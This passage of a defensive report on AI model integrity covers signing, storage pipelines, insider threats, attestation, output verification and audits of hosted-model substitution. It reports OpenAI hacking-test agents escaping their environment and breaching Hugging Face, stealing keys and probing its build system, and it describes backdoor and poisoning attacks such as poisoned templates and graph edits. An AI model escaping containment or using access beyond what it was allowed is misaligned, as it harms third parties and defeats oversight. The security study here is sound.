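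SHA-256 processes a file in order, so a GPU's thousands of small processors can't share the work of hashing one file. The method therefore cuts the model into chunks and hashes them separately. It then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one digest remains, which forms a structure called a Merkle tree. With 1,024 chunks, changing one chunk means rehashing only that chunk and the ten short combinations above it, which suits models that change a little at a time. *Sentry* (2025), by Gan and Ghodsi, used the same idea earlier.

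Faster hashing on the GPU would matter most for repeated checks on a model already in the GPU's memory, because that hashing can't overlap with a download. It could also shorten the time between checking a model and using it. For a first download, Kliukovkin's results suggest that the disk and network are the bottleneck, so a faster hash wouldn't help.

### "The digest matches, so the model is safe"

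The coding company's engineers might reason in this way after a successful check. The conclusion follows only if all of these are true:

1. The reference digest comes from the right party, for the right model and version.
2. That party approved a harmless package.
3. The digest covers everything that affects the agent's behaviour.
4. The agent runs the same bytes that the company checked.

If an attacker steals the signing key or hijacks the signer's account, a valid signature no longer shows that the package came from the right party. Kliukovkin describes how an attacker who controls the storage could pass the signature check without stealing anything, by substituting an older version, perhaps one with a known flaw, or a different model signed by the same developer. The company can prevent this by specifying the model and version it expects as well as the signer.

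A genuine signer can also approve something harmful. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, before there is a model to sign, or can alter the package from inside the build system just before the developer signs it. Google's case for signing explicitly assumes that the training infrastructure is trustworthy. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, the attackers inserted their code while the company was building its product, and the company then signed the result as normal. CoSAI cites this attack as an example of leaked signing keys, but it is a better example of a genuine signer approving harmful code.

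Developers often sign only part of a package, which leaves the rest open to undetected tampering. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested Sigstore in what it describes as a common arrangement, with a signature on the weights or program files but not on the templates and metadata around them. Its attack worked through the unsigned files. Signing and verifying the whole package would have stopped it, but the paper says that open hubs rarely do this because people treat templates and configuration as text to edit freely. An attack like ShadowLogic, which edits a model's stored graph, similarly gets past a check that covers only the weights.

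A check can't detect changes made after it runs. Kliukovkin's proposed check for KServe, a system for running models on clusters of servers, runs once, when the model's container starts. Another program with write access to the same storage could alter the files afterwards. If the model server crashes and restarts on its own, it loads the files again without a new check. Even if the files are intact, an attacker can change the copy in GPU memory, as GPUHammer and PrisonBreak did. Proving what is running requires other tools, including hardware attestation.

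If all four conditions hold, the company knows that its agent is running exactly what the developer approved. But the company can only find out whether the model behaves well by testing it.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and calls itself the first major hub to do so. IBM signs its Granite models but labels the feature experimental. HiddenLayer, which helped write the standard and so has an interest in its success, says Google's hub Kaggle is adopting it. The signing software's developers designed it so that hubs, including Hugging Face, could check signatures at upload.

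Much less is known about how many users verify signatures, and NVIDIA's announcement gives no figure for its own users. The company's catalogue shows a "Signed" badge next to each signed model, and many users probably check nothing further. The badge indicates that a signature exists, but users are relying on the hub for that, and a compromised hub could display the badge next to any model.

Kliukovkin reported in July 2026 that checking signatures on the servers that run models "remains manual". Red Hat ships a tool that can block a model from starting if its signature fails the check, but administrators have to choose which models it covers. A proposed equivalent for KServe was still under review. It would stop a model from starting if its signature were missing or invalid. If missing signatures were allowed, an attacker who controlled the storage could get past the check by deleting the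 signature file.

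## Secure storage and deployment: controlling who can change a model

To delete a signature file or swap a model, an attacker needs write access to the storage that holds it. Storage systems grant write access separately from read access, which is all a thief needs to steal the weights. Someone tampering with a model may not need read access at all, because replacing the whole file or adding a line to a chat template takes no knowledge of the existing weights. The coding company's base model is public, so the company's safety depends on how few people and programs can write to its own copy.

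The server that runs the agent only needs to read the model package, so the company can give it read-only access. Malware on that server then could not alter the stored package that every other server loads, though it could still copy the company's private adapter or alter the model in the server's own memory.

Permissions also need to be narrow. After a breach in 2024, Hugging Face planned to replace its "classic" read and write tokens, the keys that programs use to log in, with fine-grained ones, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. A fine-grained token can give a script write access to a single model, so someone who steals that token can't change anything else in the account.

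### Where protection against theft helps

Many security measures make both theft and tampering harder, because both attackers have to get in first. Others help against only one of them.

| Measure | Against theft | Against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer accounts with access, and logins that need a physical key | Helps | Helps |
| Encrypting the stored weights | Makes a copied file useless without the key | Only some kinds of encryption detect a changed file |
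| Limiting how much data can leave the network | Slows the copying of a large model | Does little, because the altered data travels inward |
| Keeping few copies | Leaves fewer places to steal from | Leaves fewer clean copies to recover from |
| Comparing digests | Can't reveal that someone copied a file | Reveals any change to the stored file |
| Write-once storage | Does nothing | Prevents overwriting |

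Limits on outgoing data help prevent theft because models are large. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, and a sudden transfer of that size stands out. Tampering can involve much less data. The 43 million weights that ProjectDiscovery retrained would fit into about 86 megabytes, and a poisoned template would fit into a few kilobytes.

Theft can also be harder to notice afterwards than tampering. SecurityWeek points out that a skilled attacker can copy the weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never find out. Tampering with a stored model changes its file, which the owner can detect if they kept a digest the attacker couldn't reach.

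Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping training data in several distant locations and hashing each copy regularly, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all of them. This conflicts with the advice to limit copies of a secret model, since each extra copy gives a thief another target. The coding company has an easier choice because only its adapter is secret.

### RAND's work and what came after it

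Most published thinking on model security starts with theft. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, examines what it would take to protect weights from theft by different kinds of attacker. A summary of the same name by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. The report estimates how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and defines five security levels. Although the report is about theft, SecurityWeek's coverage at the time also raised tampering, with the example of someone altering a factory's model to disrupt production.

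RAND's next report in the series, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also focused on secrecy. It extended the five levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, and listed 44 ways these could leak. The researchers consider know-how harder to protect than weights, because a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers while know-how is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. Weights are also easier to check for tampering, since an approved file has one exact digest.

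Banerjee and Aarne come closest to an integrity counterpart to RAND's graded levels. They want developers to check regularly that the models they serve match a reference hash, and to require several people's approval before a model goes into production. They ask NIST to write a voluntary framework with concrete technical guidance, rather than defining levels themselves.

A developer that reached one of RAND's higher security levels would keep out many people who wanted to tamper with its models. But if its controls focused on who could copy the weights out, it could in principle reach that level and still let a single engineer overwrite the production model.

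### A pipeline for the coding company

Suppose the company stops using the volunteer's file and builds its own process. An automated build service downloads the developer's signed weights, verifies them, compresses them and trains the adapter. Engineers can propose new training data or settings, but they can't write to the folder where the service saves its output. This is least privilege, the rule that each person and program gets only the permissions its job requires. An intruder who steals an engineer's password can propose a bad change but can't put an altered file in that folder.

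The service lists every file with its digest in a manifest and runs the company's tests. Two people have to approve the manifest, each with their own physical login key, so one stolen account or one dishonest engineer can't approve it alone. Banerjee and Aarne also want someone independent to confirm that the deployed model matches the approved one. They want a record of who approved the model, what tests it passed and how it is supposed to behave. The description of how it should behave is easy to neglect, but without it an investigator can't tell whether a strange behaviour was intended.

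Next, the company signs the manifest with a private key kept in a hardware security module, a separate device that produces signatures without releasing the key. Malware on the build server therefore can't copy the key and use it later to sign models elsewhere. It could still use the device to sign manifests while it controlled the server, so the device, or a separate service in front of it, should reject any manifest that lacks two approvals.

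The signed package goes into write-once storage, which blocks attempts to overwrite or delete a file before a set date. An intruder can't replace an approved model but can still add a malicious version alongside it, and a server configured to load the latest version would load the malicious one. The company should therefore configure its servers to load a specific digest. It should also check who can override the storage protection, because some cloud services offer one setting that a privileged administrator can override and another that nobody can, including the account's owner.

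Before a server loads the package, a deployment gate checks the signature, the signer, and whether this version is on the approved list. If anything is missing, the server doesn't start. The failure of Diffusers' custom-code check shows why the gate has to check the copy that the server will actually load. The gate must also cover the adapter and template as well as the base weights. Whoever administers the servers shouldn't be able to turn the gate off alone.

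All of these steps go into a log. An administrator could normally edit a log to hide their own actions, so the company sends each entry to a separate system and links the entries with hashes:

> link *n* = SHA-256(entry *n* + link *n* − 1)

If someone changes entry 40, link 40 changes, and so does every link after it. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate all of them. To catch this, the company copies the newest link every hour to a system that somebody else runs, so the administrator can rewrite at most an hour of history without causing a mismatch. The log doesn't block an attack, but the company can use it to find when a bad model went into service and which of the agent's changes to the payment code need review.

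When something goes wrong, the company returns to an earlier approved package. Write-once storage preserves the old copies, and the gate checks them again before use. Rollback fails if the oldest copy already contains the backdoor, so the company should keep versions for longer than an attack could plausibly go unnoticed. It should also control who can order a rollback, because an attacker might bring back an old version with a known flaw. A rollback restores only the model, so any flawed code the agent wrote stays in the repository until somebody finds it.

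### What one insider could still do

Suppose the attacker is the engineer who maintains the adapter. Proposing training data is part of their job, and ten poisoned examples were enough in Paxton-Fear's experiment. They add a few to the thousands of examples in the next update. The build service trains on them, the tests happen not to include the trigger, and a colleague looks at the scores and approves the update. The company itself then signs the backdoored adapter, so the gate accepts it.

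Requiring two people to approve a change ensures that a second person knows about it, but not that they understand it, since nobody can read 43 million altered weights. People can read training examples and code, so it is more useful for the second person to review those before training than to look at the finished file. The build service also has to refuse weights uploaded by hand, or the engineer could avoid the review by training the adapter at home.

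Reviewing every example takes time that a small company may not have, and it may still miss poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of the measures they recommend slow down ordinary work, which discourages companies from adopting them. They also cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model reviewing the data failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

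Other employees can get around the checks in different ways. The person who writes the tests can leave out the one that would reveal the tampering. A server administrator can alter the model in memory after the gate has checked it. Someone who runs the storage, the gate and the log could tamper with a model and then remove the traces, so the company should give those jobs to different people. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar separation for the teams that build filters for training data, though they warn that it reduces productivity and concentrates power in the few people who still see the whole process. A company with only three engineers may not have enough people to divide the jobs this way.

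When a change to a model needs two approvals, it helps if the second approver doesn't report to the first, since a nervous employee may approve whatever their manager asks for.

None of this protects the company from an insider at the model's developer, because the company would verify and approve the compromised model in good faith. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and have staff use each model to check the others' work. The coding company could likewise have a different developer's model review the agent's changes to payment code.

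### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the test environment and went looking for the answers. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first recovered action to July 9 and the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems to July 11. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13.

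The agents got in by giving a malicious dataset to the service that processes datasets. OpenAI later reported that they had run code on 41 of the machines doing this work, gained full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*).

trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) finds that nearly every later step the agents took used credentials the systems were built to accept, or permissions the systems had already granted. One stored object contained 136 keys and the login for a connector shared by several clusters (groups of servers managed together). That login had unrestricted administrator rights, which gave the agents full control of two clusters within one second. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026)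 attributes those rights to a configuration error.

The agents also found the private key that Hugging Face's systems used to sign login tokens, which let them issue valid tokens themselves. The key did not sign models, but the incident shows why it matters where signing keys are kept. If the key had been kept in a hardware module, the agents could not have copied it, though they might still have been able to request signatures while they had access to the systems.

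They also gained write access to Hugging Face's source code and opened a pull request (a proposed change) to probe the automated build system. Hugging Face's systems did deny 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys. But an attacker with full control of a cluster can usually disable a deployment gate that runs inside it, so a company needs at least one check that the cluster's administrators can't access.

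Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, three days after the agents lost access. The company said it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted demonstration apps). It made a stronger claim about its own container images (the ready-to-run software bundles its servers use) and published packages, which it said were "verified clean".

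Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published eleven days later, gave a detailed timeline. According to noze's summary, the investigators confirmed that the agents could write to source code, but found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to automated workflows. The published images and packages matched their expected digests. The agents had read one internal database without writing to it, and had opened five datasets that seemed to be connected to the test. Customers' models were not affected.

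Matching digests are good evidence that the packages are unchanged, provided the agents couldn't also edit the list of expected digests. The finding about source code is a little weaker, because investigators have to tell unauthorised commits from genuine ones. An attacker who can issue valid tokens may look like a member of staff.

The evidence is weaker still for public models. Hugging Face hosts more than three million model repositories, whose owners change them whenever they like, so no single list of approved digests exists. The company has to search its records for changes it can trace to the agents, and the result depends on how complete and readable those records are. noze reports that a simple scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and that the rest became visible once investigators worked out how the agents encoded their traffic. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face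 Incident in Plain English* notes that the finding of no writes to the database covers only the servers Hugging Face examined.

A search for tampering that covers only July would miss any earlier changes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that researchers later found OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and sent unusual files to its servers as early as May 13. The researchers stressed that they had no evidence of a breach at that time. Still, anyone who controls a user's account can generally change that user's models, and the hub would record the change as the user's own.

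Tampering seems unlikely here. The agents were looking for answers to a test, and altering strangers' models would not have helped them get any. In late July, noze noted that no outside investigator had published confirmation of Hugging Face's findings. OpenAI's report in August gave a second account of the intrusion, but OpenAI was not a neutral party.

"No evidence of tampering" therefore means that Hugging Face searched the records it had and found nothing. The coding company could establish more about its own base model. If it saved the digest of its download before May 13, it can compare that digest with the digest of the file now on the hub. A match would show that the two files are identical, whatever happened in between.

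### What leading developers say about integrity

The large developers describe their security mainly as protection against theft. When Anthropic introduced its "ASL-3" protections in May 2025, it listed two-person approval for access to model weights, stricter change management, and a rule that staff computers run only approved software. All three would also hinder tampering, but Anthropic presented the standard as a way to make weights harder to steal. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets security levels for preventing exfiltration (copying weights out of the company) and refers to RAND's levels.

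OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion includes a plan to tighten network access for research, confine the programs that agents run, automate security testing and improve monitoring. None of the plan's headings covers checking stored weights for unauthorised changes, which is a noticeable gap because the agents had also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

None of the three developers tells its customers how many people can change a production model, whether executives need a second approval, or how often anyone compares the running weights with an approved digest. A customer would also need these facts to judge a model's integrity. The developers may well restrict access, require second approvals and check the weights regularly, but keep quiet about it because details could help an attacker. An outsider can't tell which developers have these controls.

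### Official guidance and law

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* is the guidance that best fits the coding company, because it is for organisations that run AI systems somebody else developed. The US National Security Agency published it in April 2024 with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends using signatures and checksums to confirm where each file came from, and keeping models and configurations under version control with restricted access. It also recommends archiving a hash and an encrypted copy of every release in a tamper-proof place, with the keys in a separate vault or hardware module. A company that followed this advice would have most of the pipeline described above. Joint guidance on AI data security in May 2025 extended the use of signatures and provenance records to training data. Companies are not required to follow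 either document.

In August 2025, NIST proposed "overlays" that would select and adjust controls from its existing general security catalogue for different uses of AI, including single agents, groups of agents and model development. The catalogue already covers least privilege, two-person approval of changes, signed components, integrity checks and protected logs. Its controls are mandatory for US federal agencies and voluntary for private companies.

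The European Union's AI Act goes further, but for fewer systems. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The attacks it lists for providers to address where appropriate include the poisoning of training data and of pre-trained components. It is unclear how much protection it requires against insiders, because "third parties" describes outside attackers better than dishonest employees. Article 15 also doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in July moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. The coding company's agent probably falls outside Article 15, because writing payment software isn't one of the uses that the Act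 lists as high-risk.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to protect them, and the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet it. Its safety and security chapter covers insiders as well as outside attackers, but it defines the danger as unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. The security measures apply only until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. That limit makes sense for theft, but it leaves out tampering with an open-weight model after its release.

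## Proving which model is running

The coding company relies on software on the server to report that its deployment gate has approved a model. Someone who controls that server could load another model and send the same report. If the company instead paid a provider to host the model, it would know even less, because it would see only the text that came back.

The company might want proof that a machine loaded the approved files, or that a particular answer came from the approved model. The first doesn't establish the second, because a provider could load the approved model on one machine and answer most requests with a cheaper model. Special hardware can provide evidence of which files a machine loaded, and evidence about the answers comes from recomputing some of them or analysing them statistically.

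### How a machine proves what it loaded

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a processor feature that isolates a program, or a whole virtual machine, from the rest of the computer. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the server's administrators never hold. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it loaded. If the company rents a server with a TEE, the check works like this:

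1. The company calculates in advance the digest that the approved software should produce.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes what it loads. In the design described by *C8s* (2026), this measurement covers the firmware, the operating system and the program that the machine will run.
3. The company sends the server a random number. The processor returns a report containing that number and the measurement, signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report.
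4. The company checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected digest.
5. If they match, the company releases the key that decrypts the model. A server running anything else is left with a file it can't read.

The company's base model is public, so withholding a decryption key from an unapproved server would protect only the adapter. The company could also withhold the password that the agent needs for the code repositories. The server could then run a model but not access the payment code.

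The measurement doesn't automatically cover the weights, because a server often loads them from disk after it has started. The measured program therefore has to contain the expected digest of the model package and refuse to load a package that doesn't match. If it accepts any file with the right name, the report doesn't prove which model is running. Like the deployment gate's check, the report can't reveal a change made after start-up.

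### GPUs and cloud services

The protection must also cover the GPU that runs the model. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains that Nvidia's H100 depends on a main processor with its own TEE, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The customer checks one report from the processor and another from the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs release their session keys only after this check succeeds, and that the hardware encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs. Most of the slowdown from this protection comes from moving data rather than calculation, and *πCreds* (2026) reports that the slowdown is minimal for many language models.

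Customers can already rent this kind of hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes two such services, Azure Confidential VMs and Google Cloud Confidential Computing, as joint products of cloud operators and chip makers. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, uses the same idea on Apple's own chips. The phone encrypts a request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it.

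A public log matters because an attestation, like a checksum, needs a trustworthy reference digest. The coding company can calculate the digest of an open model itself, but a customer of a closed model has to get it from the provider. A match then shows that the provider is running the model it supplied the digest for, which may not be the model it advertised.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

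In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that break this protection on current server processors. Both require someone to open the server and fit a device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to memory encryption that, under a given key, always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value. TEE.fail records the encrypted values and works out secrets from the repetitions. Battering RAM makes several addresses lead to one physical location and exploits the overlap. WireTap, a third attack from 2025, also intercepts the connection to memory, but on servers with Intel's older SGX technology.

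*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that the TEE.fail attack can extract the key that Intel's TDX uses to certify attestations. Someone with that key could sign a valid attestation for a machine with no protection. Because a GPU's protection depends on the main processor's, a forged processor attestation would undermine the check on the GPU too.

Chip makers largely treat physical attacks as outside what their TEEs are supposed to withstand. AMD has introduced mitigations for some aspects of the problem, but a full repair would mean redesigning the part of the processor that encrypts memory. Intel's consumer version of SGX varied the encryption with every write and resisted these attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for better hardware isn't realistic in 2026, and proposes that an organisation should also vouch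 for the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) similarly calls for evidence of which data centre the machine is in.

How much this matters depends on who owns the server. A remote hacker can't fit an interposer, and a large cloud operator can restrict who enters its buildings. But a small provider that owns its machines can open them whenever it likes, and it may be the party the customer wants to check. Attestation is therefore good evidence that a remote intruder hasn't tampered with the model, but much weaker evidence that a dishonest owner hasn't.

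Attackers don't always need to open the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor, that extracts the secret seed used to derive the keys that sign its attestations. Customers can avoid that chip, but only if they know which chips are vulnerable.

### Recomputing an answer

The most direct way to check which model produced an answer is to run a trusted copy of the model on the same input, but the same model often produces different text when rerun. Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and a busy server may add numbers in a different order from an idle one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of a Qwen model on one input gave 80 different outputs, even though the software always picked the most likely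 token.

Most services also pick tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and the random numbers come from a seed, so two computers with the same seed draw the same numbers. For each possible next token, common software calculates

> total = the model's score for the token + temperature × the token's random number

and picks the token with the highest total. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, gives the provider's whole answer to the trusted copy, which can process it faster than it could write it. At each position the method then calculates

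> gap = total of the token that the trusted copy would pick − total of the token that the provider returned

The gap is zero when the two agree, which happened for over 98% of tokens in their tests. If the trusted copy's two best totals were 12.31 and 12.29, rounding could easily swap them and leave a gap of 0.02, but it would be a poor explanation for a gap of 4. The method averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on several kinds of hardware.

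A test like this starts by assuming that the provider used the agreed model and settings, and that any differences are harmless rounding. This is the null hypothesis, which the evidence may lead the tester to reject. Token-DiFR detected four-bit compression of the weights almost perfectly from only 300 tokens of output. It usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, the compression of just the model's working memory to eight bits.

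The choice of honest runs mattered. One widely used program ran a Qwen model correctly, but its gaps were about as large as those from the compressed working memory. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because including it would have hidden real changes. Somebody has to judge how much variation counts as harmless, because this can't be determined mathematically.

The tests covered compression, wrong settings and simulated bugs, but not backdoors. In principle, recomputing could also expose a backdoor, even if the checker doesn't know the trigger. Suppose the company's agent reads a poisoned comment and requests a malicious command. A clean copy of the model that reads the same comment would give that command a very low score. But the company would have to recheck that particular exchange, and if it rechecked a random 1% of exchanges, it would miss a single attack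 99% of the time.

The method also needs the provider to share its seed and its procedure for picking tokens. At temperature zero there is no randomness, so anyone with the weights can check a provider without its help. But a dishonest provider could use the real model for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

### Stronger proofs that need the provider's help

A provider could remove most of the uncertainty about rounding by disclosing how it ran the model. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that a correct calculation may not match bit for bit on different hardware. But *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) predicted exact outputs across four types of Nvidia GPU, given the hardware, the software versions and the number of requests the server had processed together. A verifier with that information can simply check whether the outputs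 match exactly.

Providers could also send a compact summary of the model's internal state with each answer. *TOPLOC* (2025) is one such scheme, and Karvonen and colleagues built another that detected four-bit compression from two tokens. These summaries show that the model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it, because a provider could write any text, run the approved model over it and send a valid summary.

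Zero-knowledge proofs can close even that gap, because they show that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing private inputs such as the weights. But they are far too slow for an agent. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes for each token from a model with 7 billion weights.

### Noticing that a model has changed

A customer without the weights can still record how a hosted model behaves and look for changes later. Some services return the logarithm of each token's probability along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request one token many times, average the log probabilities and compare the averages over time. This method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning and cost about a thousandth as much as earlier methods.

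Many services don't return probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) got similar sensitivity from the text alone. At temperature zero, a model should give the same first token every time. For a few prompts, though, two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding decides between them, and the first token varies. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives one token every time.

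The B3IT method finds prompts whose answers vary by sending short random inputs three times each. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then later sends each prompt three more times. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers will match by chance a quarter of the time, so relying on one prompt would raise many false alarms. The chance that all five prompts give three matching answers is about 1 in 1,000.

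The null hypothesis is that the model hasn't changed since the first recording. In tests on nine open models, B3IT ranked an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one about 87% of the time after a single step of fine-tuning. That is encouraging because planting a backdoor by retraining usually takes many steps, and the tester wouldn't need to know the trigger. But the method can't detect changes made before the first recording. It would also miss a poisoned chat template that adds nothing to the prompt unless the trigger is present.

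### Testing the identity of a model from its text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin set the pattern for identity tests in 2024 with Model Equality Testing. They collected answers from a hosted model and from a trusted copy, measured how similar the texts were position by position, and asked whether both sets could have come from the same source. Of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from Meta's published weights. (An endpoint is one provider's address for one model.)

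This test is much weaker when a provider substitutes another model for only some requests. It also has trouble when honest providers run the same model with different temperatures, hidden instructions and penalties for repeated words. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses the broader null hypothesis that the advertised model wrote every answer under some legitimate combination of settings unknown to the tester.

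Their test needs the weights, but from the provider it needs only text. It scores each answer by how surprising it would be if the advertised model had written it:

> score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The test uses the temperature that brings the scores as a group closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of unusual settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. With 200 answers, it flags a provider when the count exceeds a limit between 5 and 8, which depends on the model and the length of the answers.

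Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that appeared honest, and it would have raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits of any one endpoint. They then mixed in answers from a substitute model, which made up 10% of the total. For a Gemma model, the test caught a cheaper related model in 89% of audits with short answers and in all audits with long ones. For a Qwen model, it caught the previous release in 33% of audits with short answers and 69% with long ones. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16, not counting a few minutes of GPU time. Model Equality Testing and another earlier method caught none of the main substitutes at the 10% rate, although Mei and colleagues had adapted both methods themselves.

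Averages can hide cases that the test usually misses. In audits with long answers, it detected the previous Qwen release, served from its developer's own platform, at most 7% of the time, even when that model supplied a quarter of the answers. A provider can therefore secretly substitute a model and still pass, particularly if the two models are closely related.

### What a mismatch can mean

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the answers would be unlikely if that hypothesis were true. It doesn't identify the model that produced them or show that anyone intended to deceive. Mei and colleagues tested a provider that openly adds its own instructions to every conversation. Their test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, though nothing suggests that it was using the wrong model. When they left word penalties out of their list of legitimate settings, the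 test flagged Qwen's own developer in 27% of audits.

Compression, new hardware, software updates and mistakes can all change a model's answers. In 2025, Anthropic had infrastructure bugs that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. One bug made the model put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. When Moonshot AI compared providers of its Kimi K2 model, some matched the reference by only 61% to 72% on measures of tool calling. An agent's owner would notice that difference through failed tasks long before running a statistical test.

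Some changes are unauthorised. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the instructions given to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

### What audits of hosted models have found

The strongest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developers don't offer it. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The team audited eight models on each of three popular services, using a fingerprinting tool that compares answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints tested, 11 gave answers closer to those of a different model than the one advertised. On endpoints whose true model was known, the tool wrongly flagged 3% as substitutes and wrongly passed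 5% as genuine, so its errors probably don't explain most of the 11.

Only some of those 11 look like a customer getting a cheaper model. Two services advertising GPT-5 gave answers that resembled a small open model's, as fraud would. But one endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini looked like the larger GPT-5, and two sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like the newer 2.5 version. Careless routing would explain these three better than fraud.

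A correct fingerprint didn't guarantee correct behaviour either. All three services appeared to serve the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it scored about 37% on a medical exam through them, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish why.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial gateways, which sell access to many developers' models through one account. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise 24 models from their answers to 55 questions, then asked each gateway every question five times. The classifier recognised GPT-5 in 97% of answers obtained directly from OpenAI. Among the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%, and five scored at least 89%. The low scores suggest that some gateways substituted another model,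 but altered instructions or settings might also lower the scores, and the results describe the gateways only at the time of testing.

Silent changes seem fairly common even among ordinary providers. Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI had publicly announced one of them, a redirect of requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different model. An agent that kept requesting the old model by name would have received the new one. The causes of the other seven changes remain unconfirmed. Hourly checks would cost only about $0.52 a year per endpoint.

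These studies don't show how often models are substituted across the whole market. The resellers were popular but unofficial, the gateways were anonymous, and B3IT detects changes without showing whether they were dishonest. None of the studies found a deliberately backdoored hosted model, but their tests weren't designed to look for one.

### What the customer and the provider can each check

| Check | What the customer needs | What the provider has to do |
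|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A reliable list of expected digests | Run the model in a TEE and share its reports |
| Recomputing ordinary answers | The weights | Share the seed and its method for picking tokens |
| Testing identity from text | The weights and a few hundred answers | Nothing |
| Fingerprinting | Answers from the developer's own service | Nothing |
| Watching for change | An early record of the model's answers | Nothing |

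The coding company could use any of these checks on a provider that hosts its open base model. A customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights, so it can't recompute anything. It can compare a reseller's service with the developer's own, but it has no independent reference for the developer's service and can do little more than watch that service for changes.

Only the provider can hash the weights in its servers' memory, compare the result with the approved digest and look up who authorised a change. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways of detecting substitution from outside. They suggest that TEEs could provide real proof, but with some loss of performance and only if providers adopt them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for the customer to recompute parts of a closed model's work inside a TEE, with a tolerance for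 rounding. This would give customers something close to the check that open weights already allow, but the provider has to agree to it.

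## Regular behavioural audits: testing for bias, weaknesses and unexplained change

Even if the coding company could prove which model its agent runs, it would still have to test how that model behaves. A behavioural audit is a planned set of tests that the company repeats over time or runs on two versions of a model.

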